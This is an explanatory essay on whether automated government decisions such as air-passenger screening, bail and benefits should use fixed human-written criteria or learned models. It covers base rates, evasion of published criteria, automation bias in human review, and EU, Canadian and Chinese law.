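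Some researchers are trying to make accurate models readable. *XNNTab* (2025) presents a neural network that outperformed older interpretable models on nearly all the datasets tested and came close to opaque ones. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) changes the last step of a foundation model so that each prediction is a weighted average of the outcomes of past cases. The modified model performed as well as existing foundation models on 55 datasets. An officer using it to screen passengers could see that a flag was based mainly on, say, six earlier passengers, five of whom had carried drugs. These cases resemble a list of precedents, but an opaque network still determines which passengers count as similar, so a flagged passenger's lawyer could read the precedents but not the rule used to match them to the client.

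### Criteria that people write

The two-factor bail table would fail the human-written rule, because a program fitted its points. Dawes's equal weights come closer to satisfying that rule. People chose the facts, decided whether each one counted for or against someone, and took no weights from data. In three of the studies he collected, the correlations with the true outcome were:

| Prediction | Experts | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
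|---|---|---|---|
| Later faculty ratings of 111 students | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| First-year grades of 90 students | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Neurosis or psychosis in 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |

Fitted weights clearly beat equal weights only in the study of patients. Dawes explains that fitting is unreliable with few records, and that fitted weights may need 15 or 20 cases per fact to do better than equal ones. The study of first-year grades had nine students per fact, and the study of patients had 78 patients per fact. A border authority with millions of bookings is more like the patient study, although it may have few confirmed smugglers. A ban on fitted weights would probably make its predictions noticeably less accurate.

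The loss of accuracy also depends on whether officials know the right factors, and they may have learned the wrong lessons from experience. In the bail data, some judges released more than 90% of defendants and others only 50%, although they saw similar people. Judges released young defendants who had missed court four or more times about as often as older ones who had missed it once. They surely knew that age and missed court dates matter. But if each judge had written a points table based on their own habits, the tables would have contradicted each other, and many would have been poor.

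Writing about the PNR judgment on Verfassungsblog, Gerards similarly says it is far from obvious that profiles drawn up by officials would lead to fewer false matches than profiles drawn up by an algorithm. An authority could find out by testing both on the same bookings. A rule requiring human-written profiles would allow that test, but the authority could not adopt the algorithm's profiles even if they produced fewer false matches.

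### Images, speech and free text

All these results concern facts that somebody has already recorded in columns. Jung and colleagues deliberately left out image recognition, where each column would hold the brightness of one pixel. A mammogram has millions of pixels, and the same tumour produces different values if the patient stands an inch to the left, so no radiologist could write a table assigning points to each pixel. Speech and free text have the same problem, since a threat, for example, can be worded in countless ways.

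Breast cancer screening shows how much a learned model can add. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which reported its detection results in 2025, about 106,000 women had either ordinary screening or screening supported by a learned model. The model sorted the images by risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, who found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with its help, compared with 5.0 without it. With the model, they also had 44% fewer images to read and did not raise significantly more false alarms. Older detection software relied largely on features that engineers designed by hand, and in 2015 Constance Lehman and colleagues found that it had not improved the accuracy of screening in the United States. The two studies differ too much for a direct comparison, but a law that allowed only human-written criteria would exclude the kind of system that worked in Sweden.

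Fixed criteria can still govern what happens after a model has analyzed the image. In the Hodgkin's study, doctors recorded a few features of each biopsy, and a formula combined them. A learned model could record the features instead, and a written rule could specify which combination of findings leads to treatment. The French camera law divided the work in much the same way. The accuracy of such a system depends mainly on the learned model, whose workings nobody can read, so a court would have to rely on tests of how often the model correctly identifies what is in the image.

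### Rare events

For passenger screening, the rarity of the people sought matters more than the choice of model. Suppose 1,000,000 passengers include 100 real targets. A rule catches 80 of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else:

false matches = 0.5% × 999,900 ≈ 5,000

share of matches that are correct = 80 ÷ (80 + 5,000) ≈ 1.6%

A rule that is right about 99.5% of innocent people is thus wrong about 63 of every 64 people it flags. A better model helps less than one might expect:

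| Innocent passengers wrongly flagged | False matches | Share of matches that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 1.6% |
| 0.4% | 4,000 | 2.0% |
| 0.25% | 2,500 | 3.1% |
| 0.008% | 80 | 50% |

Halving the error rate spares 2,500 innocent people, a substantial gain, but still leaves about 31 false matches for every correct one. For half its matches to be correct, the rule would have to make about 60 times fewer false matches than it did originally. No gap between readable and opaque models on TabArena is anywhere near that large. Catching all 100 targets would matter to public safety, but at the original error rate it would raise the share of matches that are correct only from 1.6% to 2.0%.

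It is a base-rate fallacy to conclude that a passenger flagged by a "99.5% accurate" system is probably guilty, because this ignores how rare guilty passengers are. Korff (2024), in *Did the PNR judgment address the core issues raised by mass surveillance?*, argues that the Court of Justice failed to address this fallacy and calls the failure "a lethal defect". The Court did know that at least five in six automated hits were false, and it relied on officers to catch the mistakes.

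Whether this defect rules out using the rule depends on what happens after a match. A flagged passenger in the example is still more than 150 times as likely to be a target as a random one, so the rule is a sensible way to decide which files an officer should open first, but a match would be very poor grounds for arrest. False matches also add to officers' workload. If each review takes ten minutes, 5,000 reviews take more than 830 hours, and an officer who has just cleared 60 people in a row may not check the next one carefully.

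Innocent passengers suffer most of the harm from mistakes, and fixed criteria can concentrate it on a few of them. If false matches were random, someone who flies once a month would have about a 6% chance of at least one in a year. Under a fixed rule, a traveller whose ordinary habits meet the criteria is flagged on all twelve flights, while most people are never flagged. The same would happen to him with a frozen opaque model. With readable criteria, he or a supervisor could at least see which habit triggered the match and ask for an exonerating factor, which the PNR judgment requires.

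### Evading known criteria

Accuracy is usually measured on people who did not know the criteria. Jung and colleagues explicitly assume that their bail table would not change which defendants come before the court. For passenger screening, that assumption would fail as soon as the authority published its table.

In the invented records, the original points table flagged 90 passengers, of whom 31 carried drugs. All 90 had paid in cash, because nobody can reach 5 points without doing so. Suppose the authority publishes the table and 16 of the 31 smugglers switch to paying by card. The table then flags only 15 smugglers, along with the same 59 innocent people, who had no reason to look it up. The share of searches that find drugs drops from 34% to 20%, and the total cost rises from 399 to 719. Publishing the table does far more damage here than any choice between a readable and an opaque model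 would.

Keeping a model's criteria secret does not fully prevent people from gaming them. *Carnival Booth* (2002), by Samidh Chakrabarti and Aaron Strauss, showed how a terrorist group could defeat a secret profile of airline passengers. The group sends its members on harmless trips, notes who gets picked out for extra checks, and assigns the attack to someone who has always passed. This works because the profile stays the same between the trial trips and the attack, so fixing a secret model's criteria makes the method more reliable. Secrecy hides the criteria more effectively from honest travellers, who have neither the money nor the motive to run such tests, than from attackers.

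If some passengers were searched at random, the group could no longer be certain that its chosen member would pass. Random searches would also partly remedy the selective labels problem, but they mean searching people against whom there is no evidence.

Some criteria are safe to publish. A defendant who knows the two-factor bail table can lower his future score only by growing older or by reliably turning up in court, which the court wants him to do. A housing benefit claimant who reads the income limits and reports her earnings correctly isn't gaming the rules. Publishing is riskiest for criteria such as cash payment, which people can easily change without changing the conduct the authority cares about.

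The conflict between secrecy and foreseeability is therefore limited. Evasion is easiest in secret screening for crime, where the law requires the least foreseeability, while many of the facts that decide benefits, taxes and licences are hard to fake. Fraud scores fall between these cases. If the French benefits fund's checks find overpayments much less often now that it has published its weights, that will be some evidence that its fear of evasion was justified, although the drop could have other causes.

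## What other legal rules could protect the same interests?

Other legal rules could protect many of the same interests as fixed criteria, but each has a weakness. Legislators most often choose human review, but experiments suggest that reviewers miss many of a system's errors. Audits can find discrimination but can't explain why a particular person was refused, and appeals mainly help the people who bring them. A ban removes any benefits of the system as well as its risks.

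### Banning the use altogether

Some opponents of passenger screening thought the PNR judgment did far too little, because governments may still profile travellers with fixed criteria. The digital rights group Access Now responded to the judgment with *In a bittersweet ruling, EU Court of Justice allows EU-wide border surveillance*, in which policy analyst Caterina Rodelli argues that automated profiling cannot respect fundamental rights because such systems often reinforce existing racism. Excluding self-learning systems doesn't solve that problem, so the group wants a ban on profiling travellers from PNR data.

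EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, argues in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* (2022) that if five in six of the people flagged are innocent, the analysis is unsuitable for preventing terrorism and serious crime, and so fails the legal test of necessity.

That inference is hasty, since even a useful screen for very rare offenders produces mostly false matches. But EDRi also objects that the Court set no limit on errors, so "some margin of error" can apparently exceed 80%. This objection is harder to answer, but a government could address it without a ban, for example by requiring that at least one flag in ten be correct. That would rule out the hypothetical screening rule whose flags were correct 1.6% of the time.

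The best argument for a ban is that it doesn't depend on complete records, capable auditors or alert reviewers, as the alternatives do. The authority that wants to use the system usually has to pay for these. On the other hand, officers will still choose whom to search after a ban, and nobody can test an officer's choice for bias by rerunning it with a different surname, as they could with the system's.

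Bans can also be narrower than they look. Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI that predicts whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. It still allows AI that supports a human assessment based on objective facts linked to a crime. It also doesn't cover the officers' handwritten points table, because rules defined solely by people don't count as AI under the Act. Authorities may also find a way round a ban. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that police in San Francisco and Austin, which had both restricted facial recognition, had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them.

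### Preferring interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin argues that interpretable models are often as accurate as opaque ones. She has suggested banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. She also suggests a milder rule requiring anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

Unlike the readable-criteria rule, Rudin's proposal would set different requirements for different fields. It would probably require a points table for bail and allow an opaque model for mammograms, without a legislature having to list the fields in advance. It would also require authorities to prove that they need an opaque model, which few have to do now.

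The difficulty is deciding what "equally well" means. Suppose the border authority tests both models on 1,000 past cases, and the points table gets 87% right and the 400 trees 88%. The table's figure has a standard error, the typical size of a chance deviation, of:

√(0.87 × 0.13 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 1.1 percentage points

The trees' one-point lead could easily be luck. With 100,000 cases, though, the standard error falls to about 0.1 points, so the same lead is almost certainly real and the authority would be allowed to use the trees. To avoid this, a law would have to set a margin, such as three points, and require the readable model whenever the trees lead by less. The margin determines how much accuracy can be given up for readability, and a parliament ought to set it openly because a data scientist has no authority to.

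An authority that has already paid for an opaque model also has little reason to search hard for a readable alternative. A regulator could give a second team the same data and reward it for finding one. Neither the AI Act nor the GDPR contains Rudin's rule, so there is no evidence yet from Europe of how authorities respond to it.

### Testing outcomes instead of methods

Supporters of outcome testing would let an authority use any method it likes, as long as the results are accurate and fair. Their best example comes from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), in which Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a program that American hospitals used to pick patients for extra care. The program didn't use race, but it predicted patients' future costs as a stand-in for their medical needs, and hospitals spent less on Black patients than on equally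 ill white patients. Black patients were therefore sicker than white patients with the same score. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of patients picked automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Anyone reading the criteria could have seen that the program predicted cost, which sounds reasonable. Only a comparison with patients' health revealed how much harm it did. Amsterdam likewise found its welfare model's bias against women only by checking its results.

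Audits work only if somebody carries them out. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

If a tool selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. The law doesn't forbid any particular ratio. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues looked for published audits from 391 employers and found 18. They couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether their tools are covered.

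Auditors also need data that authorities often avoid collecting, such as people's ethnic origin, without which they can't count wrongful flags by ethnic group. Recent changes to the AI Act extend the legal basis for processing data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This makes audits easier, but it also means handling more sensitive data about the people the audits are meant to protect.

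Border audits would also run into the selective labels problem. They could show who is searched needlessly, but they couldn't show how many smugglers each version of the system misses unless officers searched some travelers at random.

### Mandatory human review

Human review is appealing because an official can notice a funeral, a typing mistake or a sick mother that the program has no information about, and can be held responsible for the result. The PNR judgment and most laws on automated decisions rely heavily on human review.

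A good deal of the case for it rests on how many errors the official catches. Take six hits, five of them false, which is the lowest false share in the Commission's figures. If officers keep the one correct hit and clear a share *c* of the false ones, the share of innocent people among the names they pass on is:

5(1 − c) ÷ (5(1 − c) + 1)

| False hits that officers clear | Innocent people among the names passed on |
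|---|---|
| 50% | 71% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 33% |
| 98% | 9% |

The Court required clear standards for this review but did not set a numerical one. *Regulating algorithmic discrimination through adjudication* (2023) faults the Court for overlooking automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too much, and for giving member states too little guidance on how to make the review effective.

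Experiments show that automation bias can be strong even among experts. In a 2023 study in the journal *Radiology*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions they were told came from an AI system, some of which the researchers had made wrong. Radiologists at every experience level graded about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the least experienced got 20% right and the most experienced 45%.

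Reviewers sometimes do better outside the laboratory. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screen calls about possible child abuse or neglect see a computer-generated risk score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) studied a period when a technical fault produced wrong scores. The staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though nobody had warned them of the fault. They could form their own view from the caller's account and the family's records. An officer who sees only a total from 400 decision trees has much less information.

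Evidence on public servants in general is mixed. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands and found that people did not follow an algorithm's advice more readily than a human expert's. In one experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched ethnic stereotypes, whether it came from an algorithm or a human. The 1,345 civil servants tested did not show this pattern, but they took part shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which gave them good reason to be careful.

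Readable criteria don't necessarily make reviewers better at spotting mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of New York flats with a model's help. Seeing a simple model's formula helped people predict its output, but made them worse at noticing when it had badly mispriced an unusual flat, apparently because they had too much information to take in. A readable points table gives a traveller something to dispute, but an officer may still accept its flags too easily.

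In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies. Some forbid fully automated decisions, some require that officials be able to overrule the algorithm, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. Green concludes that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies expect. Worse, the policies make it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed system, because it can present the official as a safeguard and blame that official when something goes wrong.

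Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its form of oversight works, before using one. The public would then get to review and approve the plan. The Allegheny study suggests that some agencies could produce that evidence.

An agency could also test its reviewers continuously. Airports already insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. A passenger information unit could slip bookings it knows are harmless into the queue of hits and count how many its officers clear. This would cost little and would provide a figure for *c*, which nobody has published.

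### Explanation and appeal

A right to an explanation and an appeal lets the person affected by a decision check it, and that person has the strongest motive to find a mistake. They can also add facts the model didn't have. The right works for both written rules and opaque models. EU law already entitles people like CK, who was refused a phone contract, to an explanation of what the company actually did with their data.

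The main weakness of a right to appeal is that few people use it. KFF, an American health research organisation, found that in 2023 private Medicare insurers refused about 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.7% of the refusals, and the insurers reversed or partly reversed 81.7% of those, so appeals changed fewer than one refusal in ten. The people who appealed may have had unusually strong cases, so the success rate doesn't show that most refusals were wrong. But some of the unchallenged refusals probably were. These figures cover all refusals, whether or not software was involved.

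An appeal also comes after the harm. A benefits office can repay money with interest, but a court can't give back a night in a cell or a missed funeral. Under Robodebt, the authority lost appeal after appeal without changing its formula. Appeals could replace fixed criteria only if a successful appeal obliged the authority to look for other cases with the same mistake.

### The AI Act's duties and dates

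EU law combines several of these rules. The AI Act lets authorities use learned models in high-risk fields, including opaque models and models that keep learning. But the provider, which develops the system, must manage its risks, check the training data for bias, document the system, build in automatic logging and design the system so that people can oversee it. The deployer, which uses the system, must assign trained people with the authority to intervene. Public bodies usually have to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a system.

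The EU AI Act calls for overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but it doesn't expressly require anyone to measure how many errors they catch. The Act also lets someone harmed by a decision ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right doesn't depend on the decision being solely automated, so it still applies when an official signs off on the decision.

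Most of the high-risk duties don't apply yet. They were due on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in the AI Omnibus, an amending law that came into force on 27 July, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. The new dates are:

| High-risk systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, for example in policing, migration, employment and essential services | 2 December 2027 |
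| AI built into regulated products, such as many medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The delay gives the EU's standards bodies time to finish technical standards, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). A provider that follows a published standard will be presumed to comply with the matching duties. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) describes the changes as simplification that keeps the law's main provisions. The digital rights groups disagree, complaining in EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026) that the EU weakened the safeguards before many of them had started to apply.

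Systems already in use have longer to comply. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the Omnibus clarifies this grace period. Under the Act, the duties generally apply to such a system only once its design changes significantly, though the original text gave systems intended for public authorities until August 2030 at the latest. A ministry can therefore delay the duties by leaving an old model unchanged. This rewards freezing the model, but for a reason unrelated to protecting people.

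### The reform of Article 22

Article 22, which the CJEU applied in *SCHUFA*, gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, with exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and consent. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting it as a list of cases in which such decisions are allowed. The proposal would also let a company call an automated decision necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. For example, a lender that could employ staff to read applications would no longer have to explain why it needs a program to decide alone.

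AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's chamber of labour, objects that this would make automated decisions easier. Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal* reports that the EU's data protection authorities, the EDPB and EDPS, want to keep the prohibition in principle. In their press release, the EDPB and EDPS (2026) asked for clarification to make the changes "meaningful and legally sound".

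National governments in the Council partly reversed the proposed change to the structure of Article 22. Their first draft appeared to drop it, a move that EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed. A May 2026 draft (Council of the EU, 2026) again described a right not to be subject to automated decisions, but its explanatory text still said that a company may automate a decision that a person could make. It also said that a company with several equally effective automated methods should use the least intrusive one. A lawyer could try to turn that sentence into something like Rudin's rule by arguing that a readable model is less intrusive than an opaque one.

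According to EDRi, a blocking minority led by Germany and Poland stopped the Digital Omnibus in June. The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Reporting on the deal, such as White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, focused on cookies, AI training and the definition of personal data.

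In Parliament, a joint committee draft from June largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Rudl expects Parliament to adopt its position in February 2027, after which the institutions will negotiate the final text. The old Article 22 therefore still applied in December 2026. The reform wouldn't directly change passenger screening, because a separate directive covers police work, but under the Council's May draft, adaptations to that directive should follow.

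### Do the AI Act and the PNR judgment conflict?

The AI Act and the PNR judgment don't strictly conflict, because an authority can obey both. Under the Act's recitals, calling a system high-risk doesn't make its use lawful under other EU legislation. The Act borrows heavily from product safety law, so its requirements mainly concern whether a system is well made and properly supervised, whereas the Court was deciding how far a state may go in searching everyone's bookings for suspects.

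| Form of the passenger score | AI Act | PNR judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Officers' written table | Not covered | Lawful if it meets the Court's conditions |
| Learned points table, left alone | May be too simple to count as AI | Probably lawful |
| 400 trees, left alone | Allowed, with high-risk duties | Disputed |
| Points table that reweights itself overnight | Allowed, with duties, if it counts as AI | Unlawful |

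The Act and the Court's judgment leave different gaps. The Act imposes no requirements on the officers' table, however discriminatory it is, while most of the Court's requirements apply to that kind of table. The Court based its ban on unsupervised change on a directive about airline bookings, so the ban may not protect a benefit claimant. The Act will cover that claimant if the office uses AI. EDRi expects the judgment to influence law enforcement and border control well beyond passenger data. If it doesn't, the Act will set the practical standard almost everywhere outside that field.

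### Canada and China

Canada's federal government regulates its own automated decisions according to how much harm they could do. Under its *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in force since 2019, a department uses a questionnaire to assign a system to one of four impact levels, which range from slight, brief and reversible effects to severe and irreversible ones.

A program may decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher ones. The department must also publish its assessment, explain decisions to the people affected and tell them how to challenge the result. The directive doesn't ban opaque or learned models, and departments answer the questionnaire about their own systems. It also relies most on human review where a mistake would do the most damage, even though reviewers often miss errors.

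China relies more on individual rights. Its *Personal Information Protection Law* (2021) requires automated decisions to be transparent and their results fair. A person seriously affected by a decision can demand an explanation and refuse a decision made solely by automated means. The GDPR grants similar rights, and under both laws an organisation can try to avoid the right of refusal by adding an official to the process.

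### Where people would draw the line

Much of the disagreement over fixed criteria comes from people thinking of different uses. Someone who pictures a police database wants strict limits, and someone who pictures a cancer scan finds the same limits absurd. Five facts about a use explain most of the difference:

| Use | Coercive state power? | Secret criteria? | Can an error be undone? | Can people write the criteria? | Does an appeal work? |
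|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching an air passenger | Yes | Usually | No | Yes, roughly | Rarely, since few people know of the flag |
| Jailing a defendant before trial | Yes | Sometimes | No | Yes | Only if it is fast |
| Refusing a benefit | Yes | Sometimes | Partly | Mostly | Often, for those who use it |
| Refusing a phone contract | No | Often | Usually | Yes | Yes, with a true explanation |
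| Reading a mammogram | No | Not deliberately | Often not, after a missed cancer | No | No, but a second reading can help |

State power matters because a traveller can't choose a different border police force, whereas a phone customer can try another company. That choice helps little if every company buys its scores from the same agency. The German constitutional court gave state power particular weight when it tied the permitted methods to the seriousness of the intrusion.

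Secrecy weakens explanation and appeal much more than it weakens inspections and audits, which don't depend on the traveller knowing about the flag. Supporters of fixed criteria can add that a short, stable table is much easier for inspectors to check. Their opponents can reply that secrecy already removes most of the foreseeability that fixed criteria are supposed to give the traveller.

Irreversible harm is a reason for caution before a decision, because an appeal would come too late. But it doesn't always favour fixed criteria. If a radiologist misses a woman's cancer, that harm is irreversible too, and a learned model that nobody can interpret might have prevented it.
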